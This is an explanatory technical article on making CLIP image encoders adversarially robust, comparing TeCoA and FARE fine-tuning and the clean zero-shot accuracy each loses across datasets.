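# Zero-shot accuracy lost when CLIP encoders are made adversarially robust

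## How CLIP classifies images and what adversarial training changes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It classifies a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions, so a user can apply it to new categories by typing their names, without labelled photographs or further training. Its image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, is also the visual component of larger systems such as LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

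CLIP classifies ordinary photographs accurately, but deliberate changes too small to see can make it misclassify nearly all of them. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the model trains on images altered this way. It works to a degree, but the resulting encoders usually classify ordinary images less accurately than before, and the loss tends to be largest on datasets not used in the training. Researchers have tried to reduce that loss with different training objectives, more varied images, larger encoders, and adversarial training from scratch.

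### Two encoders and one similarity score

Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP from two neural networks (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The image encoder φ maps a picture to an embedding, an ordered list of numbers. The text encoder ψ maps a sentence to an embedding of the same length. The team trained both networks from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

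The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and their lengths make no difference. With s_ij for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

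The first logarithm is close to zero when image i matches its own caption much better than any other caption in the batch. The second is close to zero when caption i matches its own image much better than any other image in the batch. The temperature τ is a single number learned in training, and a small τ magnifies the differences between similarities. Radford and colleagues capped the magnification at a factor of 100.

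Classification reuses this matching ability. The user puts each of K class names into a prompt t_k, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds all K prompts. The predicted class is the one whose prompt lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

For example, suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, and the prompts for cat, dog and truck had the embeddings (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. A picture of a cat has the embedding (12, 5), which has length 13. Its cosine similarity to "cat" is (12 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6) / 13, or about 0.97. Its similarity to "dog" is 0.86 and to "truck" −0.25, so CLIP classifies the picture as a cat. With τ = 0.1, the similarities turn into probabilities of about 75% for cat, 25% for dog and nearly zero for truck. At the maximum magnification of 100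 (τ = 0.01), the probability of cat would exceed 99.99%, but the ranking would stay the same.

If the image embedding moves from (12, 5) to (5, 12) while the prompts stay the same, the three similarities become 0.86, 0.97 and 0.51, and the predicted class is dog. An attacker who controls the pixels looks for a change to the picture that moves the embedding this way.

Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to describe classification on datasets that the model has not trained on, though it may have seen the same kinds of object. Its 400 million training images from the web surely include many cats, for example. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network that had trained on those labels. Part of CLIP's accuracy came from the wording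 of the prompts. On ImageNet, using the template instead of bare class names added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 differently worded prompts added a further 3.5. A fair comparison between a robust encoder and an ordinary one therefore has to use the same prompts for both, or a few points of difference may come from the prompts.

### What an attacker may change

Measured robustness depends on what the attacker can do. Most work on robust CLIP uses the ℓ∞ threat model, in which the attacker can change every value in an image x by up to a perturbation budget ε, as long as the result x′ is still a valid image. This limit is written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The attacker usually also has full access to the model's weights.

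Digital photographs store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, so they write the size of an adversarial change to a pixel as a fraction of 255.

| Budget ε | Largest change to a colour value | A value of 120 can become | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 level | 119 to 121 | 0.4% |
| 2/255 | 2 levels | 118 to 122 | 0.8% |
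| 4/255 | 4 levels | 116 to 124 | 1.6% |

These changes are tiny for any one pixel, but a 224 × 224 image, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker can change all of them at once in coordinated directions. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations at 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and at 4/255 as something a user might notice when looking closely.

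To find a harmful perturbation, attackers commonly use projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss to increase, and for classification this is the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example above, with τ = 0.1, moving the embedding of the cat picture raises this loss from 0.29 to 1.38. PGD starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget, and repeats the update

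$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether slightly increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 2/255, a colour value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, then to 124. A third step would take it to 126, so the projection returns it to 124.

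Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four different attacks that have no settings to tune and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models.

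Against attacks like these, undefended CLIP has essentially no robust accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 74.9% on ImageNet and averaged 73.1% over 13 other datasets, and both figures fell to 0.0% at 2/255. The smaller ViT-B/32 fails at an even lower budget. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced its average accuracy over 14 datasets from 62.03% to 0.05%. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) likewise reports that the original CLIP has the best clean accuracy among the models it compares but no adversarial robustness.

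### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is older than CLIP. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss for an image x with label y. Training is the outer minimisation, which looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. For CLIP, θ usually means only the image encoder's weights, since most methods leave the text encoder unchanged.

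In the simplest version for CLIP, which uses images with class labels, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and look up the embeddings of the class prompts.
2. Hold the encoder's weights still and run PGD on every image. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten iterations.
3. Feed the attacked images through the encoder, compute the cross-entropy loss against the correct labels, and take its gradient with respect to the weights instead of the pixels.
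4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and throw the attacked images away.

Adversarial training needs new perturbations at each step because those that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Mądry and colleagues justified the procedure with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

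The formula does not by itself imply that clean accuracy must fall. The attacker can leave the image unchanged (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss is never lower than the loss on the unmodified image, and an encoder with zero worst-case loss would also have zero loss on clean images. In practice, no encoder reaches zero worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks lost accuracy on natural images in order to gain any robustness, and that the smallest could end up predicting the same class for every image. Robust classification seems to require more capacity than ordinary classification, which is one reason to ask whether larger CLIP encoders lose less accuracy.

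Compute limits what researchers can try. Each PGD iteration takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten iterations plus the weight update take roughly eleven times the compute of an ordinary training step. AutoAttack would take far more, so researchers train with PGD and save the strongest attacks for testing, as Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness in Both Domains*. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the compute of ordinary CLIP training, which is already compute-intensive.

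Most groups have therefore chosen adversarial fine-tuning, which briefly trains OpenAI's finished encoder further on attacked images. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original CLIP. Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial pretraining, which trains on attacked images from the start and requires more compute.

### Two measures of the cost

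People describe the tradeoff for robustness with two easily confused differences in accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 70% of unmodified test images correctly, while an adversarially trained model with the same architecture and training images classifies 62% correctly, and 45% after an attack at 2/255. The clean accuracy loss is 70 − 62 = 8 percentage points. The clean-robust gap of the adversarially trained model is 62 − 45 = 17 points.

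The clean accuracy loss is how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images, while the clean-robust gap is how much an attack lowers the accuracy of a given model. If a better method raised robust accuracy from 45% to 55% and left clean accuracy at 62%, the gap would shrink from 17 points to 7, but the model would be no more accurate on ordinary images. An undefended model with 70% clean and 0% robust accuracy has a gap of 70 points but no clean accuracy loss. Mądry and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. After adversarial training at 8/255, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, which gives a clean accuracy loss of 7.9 points and a clean-robust gap of 41.5 points.

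The gap can be computed from one model's results, but the loss requires comparing two models. A clean accuracy of 62% is not enough to tell whether adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8 points or not at all, because a smaller encoder, or one trained on worse captions, might score 62% without any training on attacked images. The comparison therefore needs a non-robust counterpart, a model that is as similar as possible in architecture, data and training but was not trained on attacked images.

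Nearly all published comparisons measure a fine-tuned CLIP against the original CLIP it started from, which is a good baseline but an imperfect one. The fine-tuned model has had extra training on ImageNet, often with labels, which can raise its ImageNet score for reasons unrelated to robustness. That training can also reduce accuracy on other datasets. Xing and colleagues point out that modifying CLIP's weights degrades its generalisation even on clean images. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to robustness may therefore come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Separating the two effects would require a copy of CLIP fine-tuned in the same way on unmodified images.

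### Why zero-shot use raises a new question

A conventional classifier has a fixed list of labels built into its last layer. A network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes can only output one of those classes, so its clean accuracy on held-out ImageNet pictures covers most of what its users care about. CLIP has no such list, and people use it with labels that its trainers never thought of. Its clean accuracy is therefore a set of figures, one for each dataset that somebody might try. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues (2022) posed the resulting problem of how to fine-tune CLIP on a small set of training data so that it becomes robust on tasks outside that set.

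The toy example shows how such fine-tuning can cause errors that don't appear in the training results. Suppose the training images have only two labels, cat and truck, and fine-tuning moves the unaltered cat picture from (12, 5) to (5, 12). The picture is still classified as a cat, with a similarity of 0.86 against 0.51 for truck. At a magnification of 100, the cross-entropy loss is practically zero both before and after the move, so training does little to reverse it. But on a test dataset that also includes the label dog, the same picture is now misclassified as a dog.

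ImageNet's 1,000 prompts constrain the embeddings much more than two prompts do, but they still do little to constrain how CLIP embeds aircraft models or satellite photographs of land use. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute much of the damage to fine-tuning against a fixed set of class texts, which ignores other texts and can heavily distort how images relate to classes outside the set. The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) similarly describes the harm from standard adversarial training as a break in the alignment between images and language that CLIP learned in pretraining.

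The figures fit this account. TeCoA² is a CLIP encoder adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet labels at 2/255, using the method of Mao and colleagues. Schlarmann and colleagues measured its clean accuracy on ImageNet at 80.2%, up from 74.9% for the original CLIP. Its clean accuracy was lower than the original's on all 13 zero-shot datasets, and the average fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern with a later method, PMG-AFT, which gained 2 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 7.8 points on 14 other datasets. Testing TeCoA² on ImageNet alone would therefore show a 5.3-point gain in clean accuracy and miss the average loss of 13.1 points on the other datasets.

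## TeCoA: the first robust CLIP and its losses on unseen datasets

TeCoA is short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Mao and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, and most later methods use it as their baseline.

Conventional adversarial training teaches a network to match each attacked image to a one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, argued that this protects the network only on the task it was trained on. TeCoA instead matches attacked images to the text embeddings of their class names. CLIP's text encoder gives related descriptions similar embeddings, so an encoder that resists attacks on pictures of a "tabby cat" should also resist some attacks when the prompt is "kitten", even if that word never appeared in training.

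### The objective

For an attacked image x′ whose correct class is y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x',y)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

The numerator grows with the similarity between the attacked image and the prompt for its correct class, and the denominator sums the same quantity over all K class prompts (1,000 for ImageNet). This is the usual cross-entropy, with the same form as the image-to-text half of CLIP's original contrastive loss, except that a fixed list of class prompts replaces the captions in the batch.

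Schlarmann and colleagues omit the temperature τ from the formula, but training needs some scaling factor like it. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, so with 1,000 classes and no scaling, the loss could not fall below about 4.9, while an encoder that gave every class the same probability would have a loss of 6.9.

Fine-tuning with this loss updates only the image encoder φ and leaves the text encoder ψ frozen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, justify this by noting that the attacks they study alter only images. After fine-tuning, any class name still gets the same text embedding as before, but the image embeddings may no longer match it.

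### What the original encoder gained and lost

Mao and colleagues reported that their approach raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Mao and Yang's poster lists an average improvement of 24% across 16 datasets, with no explanation for the difference.

Schlarmann and colleagues later tested the encoder that Mao and colleagues had released, using their own stronger attack and 13 zero-shot datasets. The encoder is a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet for ten epochs (passes through the data), with two PGD steps per image at a budget of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained their own TeCoA encoder at the same budget, with ten PGD steps for two epochs, so that both encoders had 20 attack steps per training image in total.

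| ViT-B/32 encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust at 1/255 | 13 zero-shot datasets, clean | 13 zero-shot datasets, robust at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA as released | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA as retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |

As hoped, robustness transferred to unseen datasets. The released encoder's robust accuracy on them rose from almost zero to 38.2%, slightly higher than on ImageNet itself. Under attacks stronger than those used in training, average zero-shot robust accuracy was 27.1% at 2/255 and 9.8% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell by 7.6 points on ImageNet and 13.8 points on the zero-shot datasets.

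The retrained encoder had the same objective and budget as the released one but different training settings. The new settings raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 15.7 points, to well above that of the original CLIP, but raised the zero-shot average by only 2.8 points, leaving it 11.0 points below the original. Training settings therefore account for most of the released encoder's loss on ImageNet, but not for most of its loss on the zero-shot datasets.

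### Fine-tuning, visual prompts and a control

Mao and colleagues adapted CLIP either by fine-tuning its image encoder or by visual prompt tuning, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and learns a single addition to the input that is used for every image. They found that fine-tuning worked better than visual prompts when the training loss used text, and worse when it did not. A plausible explanation is that without text, nothing in the loss keeps the image embeddings aligned with the text prompts that CLIP later compares them with, and fine-tuning can then damage that alignment more than a visual prompt can.

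Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for the TeCoA loss, again with ViT-B/32 and a budget of 1/255, but fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. Their visual prompt was a learned pattern the size of the image, plus extra learned tokens inside the network. They also fine-tuned a copy of CLIP on unmodified Tiny-ImageNet images, a control that most comparisons lack. The averages cover Tiny-ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. The attack is a ten-step PGD, which is weak enough to leave undefended CLIP with some robust accuracy.

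| Version of CLIP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuned on unmodified images | 54.8% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned with TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| Visual prompt with TeCoA | 28.5% | 18.3% |

The visual prompt lowered clean accuracy by 31.5 points and raised robust accuracy by less than one point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to its having fewer trained parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Tiny-ImageNet itself the prompt did nearly as well as fine-tuning, with 44.9% against 48.8% clean accuracy and 18.6% against 19.3% robust accuracy. But on full ImageNet its clean accuracy was only 15.8%, against 43.7% for the fine-tuned encoder. Training seems to have fitted the prompt to Tiny-ImageNet's images in particular.

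Of the 13.0 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA fine-tuning lost, 5.2 were also lost by the control, which was fine-tuned on unmodified images. Using attacked images lost the other 7.8. Roughly 40% of the loss therefore came from training on a narrow dataset, not from making the encoder robust. The share varies a lot between datasets. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 46.6%, and TeCoA scored about the same, 47.0%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by less than a point, while TeCoA lowered it by 22.7. The narrowness of the data may matter less for encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has more classes and far more images than Tiny-ImageNet.

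### The length of the embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two faults in the TeCoA objective. The simpler one is that training can rescale each image's embedding by a different factor without penalty, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

This cannot explain any of the accuracy losses above, because zero-shot classification uses the same cosines. It matters for systems like LLaVA, which take the encoder's output without rescaling it to a standard length. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's original encoder with TeCoA², its average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 61.6, though changes in direction must have contributed too. They note that retraining the part of LLaVA that connects the image encoder to the language model could correct for the altered lengths.

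### Why classes outside the training list suffer

The more serious fault is the fixed list of class texts, and the gradient of the loss shows how it does harm. Let u be the image embedding scaled to length 1, v_k the text embedding of class k scaled the same way, and p_k the probability that CLIP gives to class k. Then

$$\nabla_u L=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k v_k-v_y\right)$$

Lowering the loss moves an image's embedding towards the prompt for its class and away from the prompts for other classes. The loss includes no other text, so the embedding can move away from an accurate description of the image without raising the loss.

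A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the training list has two classes, "airliner" at (1, 0, 0) and "beagle" at (0, 1, 0). A user later wants to tell apart two aircraft not on the list, "Boeing 737" at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "Airbus A320" at (0.6, 0, −0.8). Before fine-tuning, a photograph of a Boeing 737 has the same embedding as the Boeing prompt, so its similarity is 1 to that prompt and −0.28 to the Airbus prompt.

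Suppose fine-tuning removes the third coordinate from all image embeddings. Pictures at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do not move, so airliners and beagles remain perfectly separable. The Boeing photograph moves to (0.6, 0, 0), where its similarity to both aircraft prompts is 0.6, so CLIP can only guess between them. The text encoder still distinguishes the two names, but the image embeddings no longer contain the information needed to match a picture to one of them.

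Training favors an encoder that ignores the third coordinate. A typical picture of an airliner at (0.8, 0, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to its prompt and 0 to "beagle". Without the third coordinate, the first similarity rises to 1 and the second stays at 0, so the loss falls. Adversarial training favors such an encoder even more, because an attacker can't lower the picture's similarity to "airliner" by pushing it further along a coordinate the encoder ignores.

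Real fine-tuning on ImageNet does less damage than the example suggests, because 1,000 class prompts constrain most directions to some degree. But a direction that barely helps distinguish ImageNet classes can still shrink. If the third coordinate in the example shrank to a tenth of its size instead of to zero, the Boeing photograph would have similarities of 0.70 and 0.49 to the two aircraft prompts. CLIP would still classify it correctly, but the margin would drop from 1.28 to 0.21, and less typical photographs could easily be misclassified.

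Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the embeddings of 500 unmodified ImageNet images. For TeCoA², the mean squared distance from the original embeddings was 236.9, compared with 903.8 when the original CLIP was attacked at 4/255. Taking square roots, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of ordinary images about half as far as a strong attack did. Yet TeCoA² classifies ImageNet images more accurately than the original CLIP. Evidently, embeddings can move a long way while the training classes stay separable, though the measure also counts changes in embedding length, which do not affect classification.

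Results on individual datasets only partly support the explanation. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports clean accuracy for another TeCoA encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet at 1/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA | Clean accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 84.0% | 82.6% | 1.4 |
| Caltech-256 (common objects) | 83.4% | 77.6% | 5.8 |
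| Stanford Cars (car models) | 42.8% | 34.2% | 8.6 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 73.8% | 56.3% | 17.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) | 41.0% | 20.1% | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 88.2% | 72.0% | 16.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.5% | 53.5% | 13.0 |
| ImageNet (training data) | 67.4% | 52.4% | 15.0 |
| Average of 15 zero-shot datasets | 62.5% | 53.6% | 9.0 |

Classes missing from ImageNet could explain only some of the lost accuracy. They fit the small loss on Caltech, whose everyday objects overlap heavily with ImageNet's classes, and the halved accuracy on satellite images. They cannot explain why Tiny-ImageNet, which takes all its classes from ImageNet, lost 13.0 points, or why ImageNet itself lost more than the zero-shot average. CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy, though ImageNet covers its cats and trucks well. Some of these losses must come from the training settings, as the retrained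 encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues suggests, and some perhaps from the low resolution of the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images.

The average loss also understates the loss on tasks where people would actually use CLIP, because it includes datasets on which the original CLIP already did poorly. On FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the original CLIP got just 15.8% right.

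Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, blame hard labels, which mark one class as correct and treat all the others as equally wrong. A picture of a beagle should be closer to "basset hound" than to "airliner", but the TeCoA loss does not enforce this ordering.

Schlarmann and colleagues saw no easy way to recover accuracy on unseen classes after adversarial training, because retraining the other parts of a system cannot restore distinctions that the image encoder has dropped. The alternative is to prevent the drop in accuracy by changing the training objective or the data. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the encoder without class names, keeping its embeddings close to the original ones, while Xing and colleagues replaced the fixed list of class names with captions from the web.

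## FARE: preserving the original embeddings at two perturbation budgets

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) trains the image encoder without class names or any other text. Schlarmann and colleagues designed it to avoid the two faults they had found in TeCoA. Because the original CLIP encoder already embeds ordinary images well, FARE trains a copy of it to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gives the unmodified image.

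### The objective

With φ_Org for the frozen original encoder and φ for the copy in training, the loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{x':\,\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(x')\big\|_2^2$$

PGD searches within the budget for the attacked image x′ whose embedding is farthest from the target, and the weight update then reduces that distance. Neither step needs a label, so any images can be used for training. To keep the comparison with TeCoA fair, Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet, without its labels.

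The worst case is taken over a set of images that includes the unmodified one, so if the loss reached zero, the new encoder's embedding of every clean training image would match the original's in both length and direction. Systems like LLaVA could then use the new encoder without retraining. When LLaVA used FARE² (FARE trained at 2/255), its average score on the four captioning and question-answering tasks fell by 5.1 points, compared with 14.6 for TeCoA².

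In the aircraft example from the previous section, a picture of an airliner has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), and only the third coordinate separates a Boeing from an Airbus. Deleting that coordinate lowers the TeCoA loss, but it moves the embedding by 0.6, which adds 0.36 to the squared distance that FARE minimises. FARE therefore preserves details that no ImageNet class name refers to, provided the training images contain them.

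This protection has a limit, which depends on the budget. Suppose an attacker can shift the third coordinate by up to 0.45 at a budget of 2/255 and by up to 0.9 at 4/255. An encoder that keeps the coordinate has a worst-case squared error of 0.20 at 2/255 and 0.81 at 4/255. An encoder that always outputs zero there has an error of 0.36 at both budgets. Minimizing the FARE loss therefore means keeping the detail at 2/255 and deleting it at 4/255. A real encoder may be able to compute the detail from coarser features that are harder to shift, but where it can't, training for robustness discards information.

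### What the theorem guarantees

FARE controls distances between image embeddings, while zero-shot classification depends on cosine similarities between images and text. Theorem 3.1 of Schlarmann and colleagues connects the two. For any text t,

$$\left|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\right|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

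where φ_FT is the fine-tuned encoder. The proof is short. A cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so it can change by no more than the distance between the old and new image vectors after both have been scaled to length 1. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most twice the original displacement divided by the length of either embedding.

If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, its similarity to any text prompt changes by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2. This limit also applies to prompts with names that are not in ImageNet.

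Classification depends on which similarity is highest, so the bound does not by itself guarantee the same prediction. The correct class's similarity could fall by 0.2 while another class's rises by 0.2, so the theorem guarantees the prediction only if the correct class leads by more than 0.4. CLIP's leads can be far smaller. At the maximum magnification of 100, a lead of 0.046 over a single other class gives a probability of 99%.

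For example, take the earlier prompts for cat at (0.8, 0.6) and dog at (0.6, 0.8), and an image embedding at (7.5, 6.6), which has a length of almost exactly 10. Its similarities are 0.997 to cat and 0.979 to dog. Moving it by 1, to (6.9, 7.4), changes them to 0.984 and 0.994. Neither similarity changes by more than 0.016, but the predicted class changes from cat to dog.

Real displacements are also larger than 1. Schlarmann and colleagues measured a mean squared displacement of 32.7 for FARE² and 47.6 for FARE⁴ on their 500 clean ImageNet images. These correspond to distances of about 5.7 and 6.9, both less than half the distance for TeCoA². To guarantee a change of at most 0.2 after a displacement of 5.7, the theorem would need embeddings of length 57. The theorem explains why keeping embeddings in place should help with unseen classes, but testing is needed to find how many predictions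 stay the same.

### Clean and robust accuracy on 14 datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE on the ViT-L/14 encoder with identical settings: two epochs on ImageNet, ten PGD steps per image, and budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They had chosen the learning rate to protect zero-shot accuracy, based on trials of FARE⁴ on the smaller ViT-B/32. In those trials, a rate ten times higher raised robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2% but lowered average clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%.

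The test covered ImageNet and 13 zero-shot datasets. Clean accuracy was measured on all test images, and robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset under the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| ViT-L/14 encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 zero-shot datasets, clean | Clean accuracy loss, zero-shot (points) | Zero-shot, robust at 2/255 | Zero-shot, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
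| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 60.0% | 13.1 | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 67.0% | 6.1 | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 54.2% | 18.9 | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 61.1% | 12.0 | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, FARE cut the average loss of zero-shot accuracy by more than half. Robust accuracy at the same budget hardly changed, and with 1,000 images per dataset, the half-point difference could easily be due to chance. But under the stronger attack, FARE² was 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA².

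FARE⁴ was 1.1 points more accurate than TeCoA² on clean images and also more robust, by 2.3 points at 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255. Neither TeCoA encoder gives as good a combination of clean accuracy and robustness on the zero-shot datasets. This suggests that FARE² is not just a milder treatment that gives up some robustness for clean accuracy.

On ImageNet itself, TeCoA did better than FARE. At 2/255, TeCoA² had a robust accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 46.1% for FARE². Labels evidently help an encoder become robust on the labelled classes, but much of that advantage disappears on other datasets.

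FARE's advantage is less clear on smaller encoders. On ViT-B/32 at 1/255, FARE lost 3.6 points of zero-shot clean accuracy, compared with 11.0 for the TeCoA encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues retrained. The two encoders had nearly equal robust accuracy at 1/255, but at 4/255 FARE kept only 2.9%, compared with TeCoA's 9.6%. Xing and colleagues also found that FARE lost little clean accuracy, 2.6 points over their 14 datasets. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that FARE sacrificed more robustness on CIFAR-10, where it had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA (74.4% vs. 64.6%) but lower accuracy under attack (20.6% vs. 33.3%).

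### Where the remaining loss falls

An average loss of 6.1 points suggests a mild general decline, but the individual datasets look quite different.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | FARE⁴ | Loss for FARE² (points) | Loss for FARE⁴ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 83.3% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 84.7% | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 99.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 0.8 | 3.3 |
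| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 31.8% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 22.0% | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9% | 50.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 79.2% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 58.1% | 8.6 | 21.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 18.3% | 37.2 | 44.3 |

EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of FARE²'s total loss, and its scores there are not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Over the other 12 datasets, FARE² lost an average of about 3.3 points and TeCoA² about 11. The average over all 13 datasets therefore understates how much FARE helped on most of them and hides its failure on EuroSAT. The loss on Aircraft looks small only because the original CLIP did poorly there. As a share of the original accuracy, FARE⁴ lost more on Aircraft (31%) than on Flowers (27%) or Cars (18%).

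The TeCoA control in the previous section lost 5.2 points from ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. FARE cannot lose accuracy this way, because with a perturbation budget of zero the original encoder already has a FARE loss of zero and training would not change it. FARE's drop in accuracy therefore comes from training on attacked images, though the choice of images may still affect which evaluation datasets lose accuracy.

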